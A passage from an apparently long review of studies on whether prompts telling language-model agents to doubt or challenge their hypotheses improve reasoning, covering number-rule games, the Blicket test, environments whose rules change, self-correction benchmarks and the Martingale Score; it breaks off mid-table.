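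Extra reasoning doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-14B, which gained 24 points from Dual-Goal with 1 percent more tokens. QwQ-32B gained 9 points from Think-in-Opposites while writing less. So for at least some models, the prompts did more than increase the amount of reasoning, but measuring how much more would require a comparison at equal token budgets.

### What the score leaves out

An episode counts as a success if the model names the hidden rule at any point. A model that names the rule in round 8 and drops it in round 9 still succeeds, so the score doesn't show when a model abandons a correct answer. This is a serious gap because the program never confirms a correct guess. The model must decide from its own tests when to stop revising its guess, and a standing instruction to try opposites might lead it to keep revising after it has found the rule.

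The score also favours models that change their guesses often, because they have more than 40 chances to name the rule and a wrong guess is not penalised. Some of this variation is due to chance. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B redo 100 of its guesses ten times each from the same history, 82 percent of the repeats matched the original. A prompt that made a model change its guesses more often could therefore raise the success rate without improving the model's final belief. Scoring the last guess as well would show whether this had happened, and the researchers have released the full outputs needed to do it.

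The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is not a reliable guide to success. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-14B cut the ratio from 0.72 to 0.19 but raised the success rate from 23 to 34 percent. In a side experiment, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed five guesses and four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rates rose by 0 and 2 percentage points. The smallest model's success rate rose by 9 points.

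Even without a challenge prompt, the models found 69 to 79 percent of the rules in that experiment. The short list makes the game much easier, since naming five of the twelve rules at random would include the right one 42 percent of the time. Still, the high scores suggest that much of the difficulty in the main game is thinking of the right rule. An unusual test may help because an unexpected "yes" brings a new rule to mind.

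### The Blicket test

Developmental psychologists devised the Blicket test to study how children work out causes. Some objects in a room are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. The machine follows either an OR rule, where any blicket turns it on, or an AND rule, where all the blickets must be on it together. The player places objects on the machine, sees whether it lights up, and has to name the blickets and the rule.

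Jhaveri and colleagues added a third rule, in which exactly one blicket must be present, and ran 192 episodes with four or eight objects. They rewrote Think-in-Opposites for this task to tell the model to form a hypothesis, pick a feature of that hypothesis and test the opposite. This version is closer to a true challenge prompt than the number-game version. They did not test Dual-Goal, because they saw no clear opposite to a set of blickets plus a rule.

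With the prompt, the average share of games solved in thinking mode rose from 52 to 62 percent. More than half of that gain came from one model, Qwen3-32B, which rose from 57 to 86 percent, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B each gained 2 points. The average without thinking mode did not change. Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 64 to 56 percent, even though it followed the prompt by raising its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests from 1.00 to 1.33.

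*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same test, found that models handle OR rules well but struggle with AND rules. An agent that expects an OR rule may try each object alone, see the machine stay off every time and conclude that none of them is a blicket. But under an AND rule, the machine would stay off in all of these trials even if some of the objects were blickets.

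Several prompts failed to remove this bias. One, a general self-critique prompt, told the model to reflect on its plan and "self-evaluate any potential issues" before acting. The researchers label it Reflexion, though it is a single instruction with no memory of earlier attempts.

Making the model state alternative hypotheses did work. The model first writes many different hypotheses as short Python functions, and the program discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model is then instructed to choose actions that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. After each action, the program runs every function and deletes those that gave the wrong prediction. With enough hypotheses at the start, GPT-4o did as well on AND rules as on OR rules in games with eight objects.

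Like a challenge prompt, this method has the model propose alternatives, but a program keeps the list and removes any that the evidence rules out, so the model can't skip the test or favour its first idea. The method requires more work at the outset, with up to 96 functions to write, and it only suits beliefs that a program can check.

### Training the habit into the model

A developer could train the model to behave as if it had read the instruction, rather than repeat the instruction at every step. Jhaveri and colleagues collected 72,000 test turns from games played with Think-in-Opposites and trained models to produce the same turns after the baseline prompt. They used separate rules for training and testing.

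Qwen3-32B, trained on its own prompted games, rose from 41 to 64 percent on the number game, slightly above the 61 percent it reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, rose from 21 to 35 percent, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 44 percent when trained on the larger model's unprompted games and 59 percent when trained on the larger model's prompted ones. So copying a stronger player helped a good deal, and the opposites strategy helped further. The researchers did not train a model on its own unprompted games, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from practice with the format.

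Some of the benefit carried over to the Blicket test. The trained Qwen3-32B scored 77 percent there, compared with 57 before training and 86 with the prompt. The trained Qwen3-8B gained only 2 points.

The researchers also gave the trained models competition mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, the program told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 percent of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33 percent before training, and 40 percent of a harder set, up from 30. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small enough to be due to chance. The improvement in mathematics from training on number triples is surprising, but this setup can't show whether doubt would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which is its main danger, because the program rejects only wrong answers and stops at the first correct one.

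### When models look for counterexamples unprompted

The gains from prompting may shrink as models improve, because some newer models already choose tests that don't fit their current hypothesis without being told to. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had twelve models play 100 games that used words instead of numbers, without a challenge prompt. For example, a game might show three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". The player proposes three more items at a time, states its hypothesis, and can guess at any point. It is told whether each guess is correct and has 20 turns.

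This design deliberately makes the first guess too narrow. Klayman and Ha showed that when a wrong guess is too narrow, only an incompatible test can refute it. To check how often this case arose, the researchers had a model compare the player's hypothesis with the hidden category at every test. For almost all the players, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests. In most of the remaining tests, it partly overlapped with the category or shared nothing with it, so a compatible test could also refute it.

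GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, at 75 percent, and only 27 percent of its tests were compatible with its hypothesis. The models without extended reasoning chose compatible tests 66 to 82 percent of the time, and the best of them succeeded in 41 percent of games. Across the twelve models, those that relied more on compatible tests succeeded less. Game difficulty may explain part of this association, since players both succeeded least and used the most compatible tests when the hidden category was "artifact".

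A model like GPT-5.2-Chat has little to gain from a prompt that asks for more incompatible tests, because it fails in other ways. In 92 percent of the games it lost, it proposed at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their spelling, when the answer was a category of things. It also spent more of those games on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that stronger models sometimes reached the correct category and then either ran out of turns or abandoned it without making a guess. They don't give a rate, but the models made this error without being told to doubt, and the number game's score can't detect it.

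### Being told the hypothesis is wrong

In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) had agents set the values of three to five variables, observe the result and try to work out the formula that produced it. In one condition, a verifier with access to the true formula reported whether each hypothesis was correct. This is much stronger feedback than a challenge prompt, which can only suggest that a belief may be mistaken. Another condition, guided inquiry, combined the verifier with a fixed order of steps, an instruction to change one variable at a time and advice on interpreting the results.

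The table shows the average share of 174 formulas that seven models found when they had no worked examples.

| Condition | Formulas found |
|---|---|
| Unguided | 7.1% |
| Unguided, with the verifier | 8.4% |
| Guided order of steps only | 8.9% |
| Order of steps and advice on interpretation | 9.3% |
| Order of steps and one variable at a time | 12.0% |
| Full guidance | 13.8% |

Reliable feedback that a hypothesis was wrong added little more than one point. Instructions on how to experiment added far more, even though the guided agents could make fewer observations (at most 16 with three variables, compared with 19). With guidance, 92 percent of the agents' experiments changed a single variable, compared with 22 percent without it. An agent that changes several variables at once can learn that its formula is wrong without learning which part to fix.

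The models were old and weak at this task, and guidance helped some more than others. With full guidance, Llama-70B's score rose from 12.6 to 24.7 percent, while GPT-4o's rose only from 16.1 to 19.5 percent. The agents also kept repeating earlier hypotheses. In a hand-labelled sample, guidance cut Qwen-32B's rate of repeats from 44 to 22 percent when it had no worked examples. With three worked examples, guidance raised the rate from 17 to 35 percent, although it still helped the model find more formulas.

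## Experiments in environments whose rules change

The hidden rule in the number game stays the same for all 45 rounds, so the agent only has to find it. At the chest, the lock changes after the agent has found a rule that works. A direct test would let an agent learn a rule in an interactive environment, change the rule without notice, and compare plain revision with a challenge prompt. A short search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that does this. The closest ones either give the agent a different kind of instruction or keep the wording the same in every condition. Other comparisons are also often missing in this field. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that many papers on language-model agents have no baseline without memory and no test that removes parts of the context.

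### A rule for switching tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) came closest to testing this. Its agents schedule meetings using 15 interchangeable tools, divided into three groups. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other two return only a failure message. The working group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65, but the tools' names and descriptions stay the same. At turns 40 and 65, Ye saves the session and continues it three times, each time with a different group working. One of the three runs keeps the same working group as before, so every change can be compared with a run that has no change.

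In one condition, the agent has only its usual instructions, which amounts to plain revision. In the other, Ye also tells it to reuse the tool that succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Accuracy, plain revision | Accuracy, switching rule | Turns that missed the working group when it was a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
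| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

Accuracy here is the share of calls an agent sends to the working group after each change point, multiplied across the change points. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two change points scores 0.25.

This score exaggerates how stuck GPT-5.5 was. When the working group first changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87 percent of its turns under plain revision. Its accuracy was low because it kept calling the other groups as well. Much of its rise from 0.14 to 0.86 therefore comes from dropping unnecessary calls, not from giving up a wrong belief. The last column measures escapes better, and it shows that the instruction removed the remaining failures for the two stronger models but did little for the two weaker ones.

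The instruction contains the right policy for this environment, so it isn't a challenge prompt. The working tools never fail, so a single failure proves that the agent has the wrong group. An agent that follows the rule can't commit a false abandonment. At the chest, where the key sometimes jams and few locks have changed, an agent following the same rule would drop a belief that is probably still right. Ye suggests using unreliable tools as a next step, so that no single result reveals the change. The experiment also had no placebo instruction, though extra text alone seems unlikely to produce gains as large as those of the stronger models.

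A general warning that a rule will change seems to help much less than an instruction about what to do when it changes. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed several times. Although the instructions warned them of this, all the models were far less accurate than people. The experiment used older models, and it had no condition without the warning, which means it can't show whether the warning helped.

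### Assumptions that fail in a terminal

Software agents start a job with many assumptions, for example that they can write files to a certain directory. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, made one such assumption false in each of several hundred command-line tasks and left the goal the same. The change is in place before the agent starts, so the assumption comes from the model's training rather than from anything the agent learned during the task. The agent still has to notice that something is different and change its plan.

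On 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 percent on the original versions to 53.4 percent on the changed ones. When the researchers described the exact change in the task instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the lost performance. A prompt to challenge assumptions doesn't describe the change, so models given one would probably recover less.

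Many failures came after the agent had noticed the change. A language-model judge labelled each turn of the runs. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 81 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80 percent. But GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78 percent of runs, and Grok-4.20 in only 47 percent. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry what had already failed.

Singh and colleagues tested a prompt that has the agent label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This reminds the agent that revising is an option without telling it to doubt anything. They tried the prompt on a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained on changed environments. Success on changed tasks rose from 29.5 to 32.6 percent, equivalent to about four of the 140 tasks. Success on the original tasks rose from 59.8 to 61.3 percent, so there was no sign that the labels made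 the agent abandon plans that worked. Training the model with the labels from the start brought its success on the changed tasks to 37.9 percent.

For some models, more reasoning without a challenge prompt made a larger difference than prompting did. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the changed tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9 percent at its high one. Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its medium one. If a challenge prompt makes a model write more, part of its benefit could come from the extra reasoning.

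### What happens when a learned rule changes

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, built an environment in which the agent does have to learn the rule before the rule changes. In each of 256 episodes, the agent has a role, such as supervisor of a production line, and chooses one of four actions for each case, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. The cases come in 12 batches of eight. Each case has eight numerical fields, but only three affect which action is best, and the agent doesn't know which three.

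Before each batch, the agent can create up to 16 test cases, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would earn in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant fields stops mattering and another field takes its place. The effect of a second relevant field also reverses, so if high values used to call for a stronger action, they now call for a weaker one, and vice versa.

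The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for near-misses and sets random choice at 0 and perfect choice at 100. Of the eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash did best with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, scored below 13. The six that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They recovered only partly and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels in the last two batches.

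The researchers also asked each agent, just before the change and again at the end, which fields mattered and in which direction. The two reports were identical in 36.3 percent of episodes overall, and in 65.6 percent for GPT-6 Luna, 21.9 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 12.1 percent for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The overall figure is too high as an estimate of how often agents kept a belief that had been correct before the change, because some agents had no correct belief to update. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave identical reports in a third of its episodes, but fewer than one in 200 of its reports before the change named exactly the right three fields.

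Agents identified new fields more often than reversed ones, with 33.5 percent of replacements identified and 10.8 percent of reversals. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change.

One episode with GPT-6 Sol shows that an agent can miss a reversal even when it has the evidence. Before the change, a falling production rate called for stronger action, and the agent had this rule right. The change reversed the rule, so that a rising rate called for stronger action. The agent ran two probes that differed only in the production rate, and the results fit the new rule. With the higher rate, the second-strongest action earned more and a milder one earned less. But when the next batch included a case with a steeply falling rate, the agent chose the strongest action, which was right under the old rule and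 earned close to the lowest possible payoff under the new one. Its final report named the new field correctly but still gave the old direction for the production rate.

### The warning was already in the prompt

The large drop, the incomplete recovery and the identical reports all occurred under the standard prompt, which already contains a mild challenge with a sensible trigger, so these results don't come from plain revision. Agents are told that the rule may change and that, when a batch scores much worse than before, "your rule is wrong or the rule changed after the previous batch". The prompt also includes a suggestion to consider more probing.

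The warning's effect is unknown because every condition includes it. The one other ablation in the appendices changes how the researchers draw the cases, not the wording of the prompt. Rerunning the 256 episodes without the two-sentence warning would provide the missing direct comparison.

### Forcing agents to look more

To test whether agents fail because they probe too little, the researchers required a minimum number of probes before every batch. They report that the average number of different probes per episode rose from 33.9 to 53.8, while calibrated accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The probe and accuracy figures each leave out one of the seven models, and not the same one. Across all seven, probes rose from 43.2 to 63.3 and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a drop well within what chance would produce.

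| Model | Probes per episode | Calibrated accuracy | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 → 20 | 8.1 → 4.1 | 6% → 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 → 17 | 12.3 → 14.3 | 14% → 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 13 → 26 | 20.6 → 22.0 | 10% → 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 → 68 | 35.1 → 32.3 | 10% → 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 → 58 | 37.7 → 38.7 | 26% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 113 → 133 | 52.9 → 53.3 | 45% → 49% |
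| GPT-6 Sol | 99 → 120 | 61.9 → 54.0 | 48% → 51% |

GPT-6 Luna made three times as many probes but scored slightly worse. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in this comparison, scored almost 8 points lower. The last column is a little more encouraging, since five of the seven models got better at identifying what had changed. Qwen3.8-27B improved by 13 points on that measure, but its accuracy rose by only one point.

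This counts against any challenge prompt that works only by making an agent gather more evidence. In the break-even formula, such a prompt raises the cost term without increasing the number of escapes. The comparison is imperfect because an agent forced to probe must do so before every batch, even when it has nothing to find out. An agent that probes because of a specific doubt might choose better probes.

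Wang and colleagues think poor probes are the likely problem, though they didn't measure probe quality directly. Their main evidence comes from another condition, in which the agents could still see the earlier cases they had acted on and the results. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on average, so most of the models could use good evidence when they had it. But they were no better at noticing the changes, identifying 21 percent in this condition and 23 percent in the standard one. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by 3.9 points. With so many old results in view, it cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated one, and many of the results it relied on were out of date.

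### Why repeating an old test is different

Agents tended to identify more of what had changed in episodes where they repeated more probes from before the change, although more probing in general did not raise the score. The rank correlation within each model averaged 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and close to zero for the three weakest models.

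A likely reason is that results in this environment have no randomness. The same case always earns the same amount under the same rule, so if repeating a case gives a different result, the agent can tell that the rule has changed, even without knowing what the rule was. At the chest, the agent would need several repeats to be as sure. A surprising result from a *new* probe is harder to interpret, because the agent may have had the old rule slightly wrong.

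The correlation doesn't show that repeating probes causes agents to notice changes, since an agent that already suspects a change has a good reason to go back and check. Forced probing hints that repeating probes is not enough by itself. Under it, Gemma-4-12B went from almost no repeated probes to about five per episode but identified no more changes than before. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most probes of any model, 16 per episode, but identified fewer changes than Gemini-3.8-Flash did with 10.

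The standard prompt also discourages rerunning old probes. It includes an instruction to avoid redundant probes, with repeating the same case as an example. That advice stops being good once the rule may have changed. An instruction to rerun three old probes after a bad batch would be easy to test and more specific than an instruction to doubt.

### Evidence that agents see and do not use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied agents' failure to use evidence in tasks where no rule changed and the agent had no wrong belief to give up. They planted the complete solution to a task in the agent's environment, for example as a file called solution.sh in its working directory. Then they counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it opened or ran it.

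On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs and used it in 37 to 50 percent. On AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, music and payment apps, the help text listed a command that returns the full solution. The models saw that text in more than 90 percent of runs and called the command in fewer than 7 percent.

The agents did not leave discoveries unused out of caution. A language model reviewed the reasoning that followed each unused discovery and found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. For GLM-4.7, the reasoning did not mention 76 to 99.6 percent of the unused discoveries, depending on the benchmark. The file name also made little difference.

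The researchers tried five prompts on the Terminal-Bench tasks with the model gpt-oss-120b, making ten attempts at each task.

| Prompt | Runs that used the solution | Success with a planted solution | Success on the ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 23% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| Explore the environment first | 29% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Explore, and be curious | 30% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
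| Explore, and reflect after each command | 31% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| Explore, and investigate every file | 37% | 55.9% | 44.5% |

The curiosity prompt, which includes the line "Do not assume the provided instructions outline the only or the best approach", is the closest to a challenge prompt. It raised the two most important rates, use of the solution and success on ordinary tasks, by one point each over the instruction to explore. Both rates were highest with the most concrete instruction, which was to look at every file.

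The reflection prompt has the agent compare the output of each command with what it expected, which is close to a required test. The version printed in the appendix also includes the instruction to investigate every file. If the agents received this wording, adding reflection to the best prompt reduced use of the solution from 37 to 31 percent. However, the appendix may contain a copying error.

Timing mattered more than any of these differences in wording. In another test, Engländer and colleagues kept the best prompt and added a message when the solution first appeared, asking the agent to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 percent, and success from 55.9 to 60.0 percent. The message did not mention the file, but the program could time it correctly only because the researchers knew where the solution was. Developers seldom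 know when an agent has just seen something important, though after a rule change the program can at least use a run of failures as a signal to send the message.

### Models that revise without a prompt

In some settings, agents give up their beliefs too easily, which is the opposite of the problem that challenge prompts are meant to correct. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested five models on seven existing datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. The models chose experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers used a language model to identify the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, and a formula to infer those beliefs from the experiments they chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

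They then checked whether the direction of each change in belief was predictable. A rational agent that expected its estimate to rise after the next batch would have raised it already. An agent is entrenched if its high estimates tend to go higher and its low ones lower, and it is overreacting to new data if both tend to move back toward the middle.

Errors in measuring the beliefs can look like overreaction. Suppose a model gives an option a 30 percent chance throughout, but the first measurement comes out at 40. The next one will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have changed its mind when it hasn't. The researchers corrected for this, and every model still overreacted on every dataset. The largest shift came with the first batch of results, when the models went from background knowledge to data. Later changes were closer to what a rational agent would do.

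An instruction to doubt would suit such a model poorly, because the model has little entrenchment to correct and the instruction could increase false abandonments. But the rules in these datasets never changed, and most of what the models gave up so quickly was knowledge from training. Dropping a general expectation about chemistry after the first batch differs from dropping a rule that has worked on ten visits to a chest.

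Prompting these models to look elsewhere might not help either. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 percent of cases, yet they kept proposing experiments close to those already in their context. The strength of their stated intent to explore was unrelated to how new their choices were. Removing the history from the context restored exploration.

Models can also switch quickly when the evidence is clear. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), models learned which response went with each stimulus, and then the correct responses reversed without warning. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after the reversal. After one error, the models, like people, reversed their responses, including those to stimuli they had not yet seen under the new rule.

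Results differ when feedback is noisy. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 100 times, where one paid out on 75 percent of visits and the other on 25 percent. At the lowest-randomness setting, the models switched planets after 1 to 10 percent of their losses. The odds never changed, so staying put was usually right. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The same habit would lead to more losses if the planets swapped odds halfway through, but the experiment didn't test this.

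*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, covers a situation between these two. The researchers took successful runs in which agents looked up facts to answer multi-step questions, replaced one important search result with a false or useless one, and let the agents continue with unaltered results. They did this in 3,175 runs with three models. No prompt told the agents to doubt anything, and 87.5 percent of the runs the researchers judged still ended with the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of runs, depending on the type of corruption, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent.

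That is a high rate for plain revision, though the task was easier than a rule change. The agent had one bad result among many good ones, whereas an agent at the new lock has ten good memories that all mislead it. A right answer is also weak evidence that the agent corrected itself. In 54.8 percent of runs it recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and some models may have known the answer from training. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant results but usually missed false ones that read well.

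A loosely worded prompt could make an agent doubt either its hypothesis or the evidence against it. *ToolGate* (2026) includes a test in which a tool falsely reports that an object is missing from a picture. Without a special prompt, the agent's correct belief that the object was present collapsed, and a sceptical prompt only partly restored it. The agent should have doubted the new observation in that test. But at a chest with a new lock, the same scepticism would lead it to dismiss each failure as another jam and keep turning the key.

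## Trials of general self-critique prompts on longer tasks

A general self-critique prompt gives the agent even less direction than a loosely worded challenge, and often no new evidence comes with it. It could still help if recognising errors is easier for models than avoiding them. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey, identifies this hypothesis as underlying research on self-correction.

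In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked models "could you be wrong?" after they had answered a question. The models then listed errors, biases, contrary evidence and alternatives that their first answers had not mentioned. This is encouraging, but most of the questions came from articles about the biases of language models, so the first answers were likely to be faulty. The demonstration therefore can't show what the prompt does to a good answer.

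### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both effects together in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
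| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to a program that checked the model's answers against the correct ones and stopped the review once they matched. With this program, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7 percent. Because the program stopped the review at a correct answer, the model never had a chance to abandon one.

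GPT-4-Turbo scored below its original results with each of three wordings of the review prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On multiple-choice questions, the review prompt may also have pushed them towards another plausible option. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning on rebus puzzles, still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable.

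Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks and found that a second pass improved the pooled results on every benchmark. The rates below, calculated from their results, show how often the second pass corrected wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones.

| Model and task | First answers wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
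|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 21% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning (multiple choice) | 16% | 25% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning (multiple choice) | 65% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert knowledge (multiple choice) | 89% | 12% | 77% |

In the first task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These are hard to find but easy to check, so the review can work as a real test. In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up 77 percent of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11 to 13.5 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the agent at the chest, it had little to lose, because so few of its first answers were right.

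Stav and colleagues did not control for the extra computation, as Mirzaei did, so it may account for some of the gains.

### The Martingale Score

The *Martingale Score* measures whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief changes as it reasons, rather than whether its answer is right. If the model is rational, the starting belief shouldn't predict the change. The test for entrenchment in the biochemical experiments checks for the same thing.

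To compute the score, the researchers take many questions, record the model's belief before and after some reasoning, and fit a straight line:

> change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The score is the slope, *M*. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. A slope of zero means that the starting belief doesn't predict the change. The following invented example has four questions and two reasoners.

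| Starting belief | Change for reasoner A | Change for reasoner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The starting beliefs average 0.5, and each reasoner's changes average zero. Each starting belief's difference from 0.5 is multiplied by the change beside it, and *M* is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared differences. For A this gives 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 0.2. For B the products add up to zero, so *M* is 0, even though B changes its beliefs by more. A score of zero doesn't show that the changes were correct, since a model that changed its beliefs at random would also score zero on average.

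The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. The critical-thinking prompt began "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong". A prior-conforming prompt told the model to give only arguments for its existing belief. The third condition had no system prompt.

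The mean scores were 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt. The 95 percent intervals extended about 0.014 to 0.018 either side of each mean, so they overlap heavily. The critical-thinking prompt also made only a tiny practical difference. If a model started with a belief of 0.1 on one question and 0.9 on another, the two beliefs would move apart at these scores by 0.060 per reasoning step with no prompt and by 0.058 with the critical-thinking prompt.

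The researchers report that the critical-thinking prompt reduced entrenchment in forecasting but not in the other two domains. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover the half of the experiment in which the six models reasoned step by step. In the other half, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Domain | Prior-conforming prompt | No prompt | Critical-thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
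| Forecasting | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Forum opinions | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Paper decisions | −0.002 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for over 90 percent of the forecasting reduction. Its score fell from 0.076 to 0.007 with the critical-thinking prompt, while the scores of three of the other five models rose slightly.

The paper-decision results also raise doubts about the measure. Three models had negative scores there with the prior-conforming prompt, which should have made them more entrenched. The published means are closer to averages that ignore minus signs than to averages that keep them. With the signs kept, the averages across all settings are 0.064 for the prior-conforming prompt, 0.070 for no prompt and 0.066 for the critical-thinking prompt. The critical-thinking prompt makes little difference whether or not the signs are kept, but the measure may miss some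 of its effects, since it doesn't clearly detect the effect of the prior-conforming prompt.

### A checklist every three steps

A model may no longer be attending to a reminder from the start of a task by the time it matters. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested a prompt that repeats the review during the work. The agent alternated between reasoning and acting (ReAct), and after every three steps it filled in a checklist covering the state of the task, consistency, assumptions, direction and what to do next. Huang compared this method with ReAct alone and with answering directly. Two models tried ten problems in each of six domains with each method, for a total of 360 runs.

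The table gives the scores for four of the domains, with Qwen2.5-72B before the slash and Llama-3.3-70B after it.

| Task and measure | Direct answer | ReAct | ReAct with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, correct | 10 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Logical inference, correct | 30 / 40 | 30 / 50 | 30 / 40 |
| Household plans, actions included | 100 / 92 | 90 / 90 | 93 / 88 |
| Household plans, correct order | 80 / 70 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 60 |
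| Financial questions, within 5% | 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

The checklist beat ReAct in two of the household results but never beat a direct answer, so Huang's statement that it never outperformed either baseline is slightly too strong. With ten problems per cell, a single problem can account for a ten-point difference, so these scores aren't enough to establish that the checklist does harm.

The transcripts give clearer evidence of why reflection didn't help. In an audit of 100 of Qwen's reflections, 90 were stock phrases such as "No unsupported assumptions", and only eight identified a real problem or led to a change of course. Across 60 problems, reflection changed none of Llama's answers and only one of Qwen's, which was wrong both before and after. The checklist made the transcripts 30 to 60 percent longer, and a quarter of Llama's runs hit the length limit before they finished.

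Eighty-five percent of Llama's runs contained no properly completed checklist, so its results show that the instruction failed, but not what would happen if the model followed it. Qwen is the better test because it completed the assumption check, but it identified no assumptions to doubt.

Huang attributes this to the same model being "both thinker and auditor" in one stream of text. The model has no separate record of its assumptions to inspect, its reviews come at fixed intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong, and nothing forces it to change its next step. After failing three times to open the chest with the key, such an agent could write "Assumptions: none unsupported" and then try the key again.

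### Reflection in games with rewards

A review can draw on more information when the agent has just seen the result of an action. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, tested this kind of review in four small games. Every agent saw the rules and its full history of actions and rewards. In the reflection condition, the model also reviewed that history after every move and wrote itself a short suggestion. The method adapts Reflexion but clears the suggestions at the end of each episode.

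The table shows median scores over three runs, without and then with reflection. Higher is better in every game.

| Model | Two slot machines | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi | Messenger |
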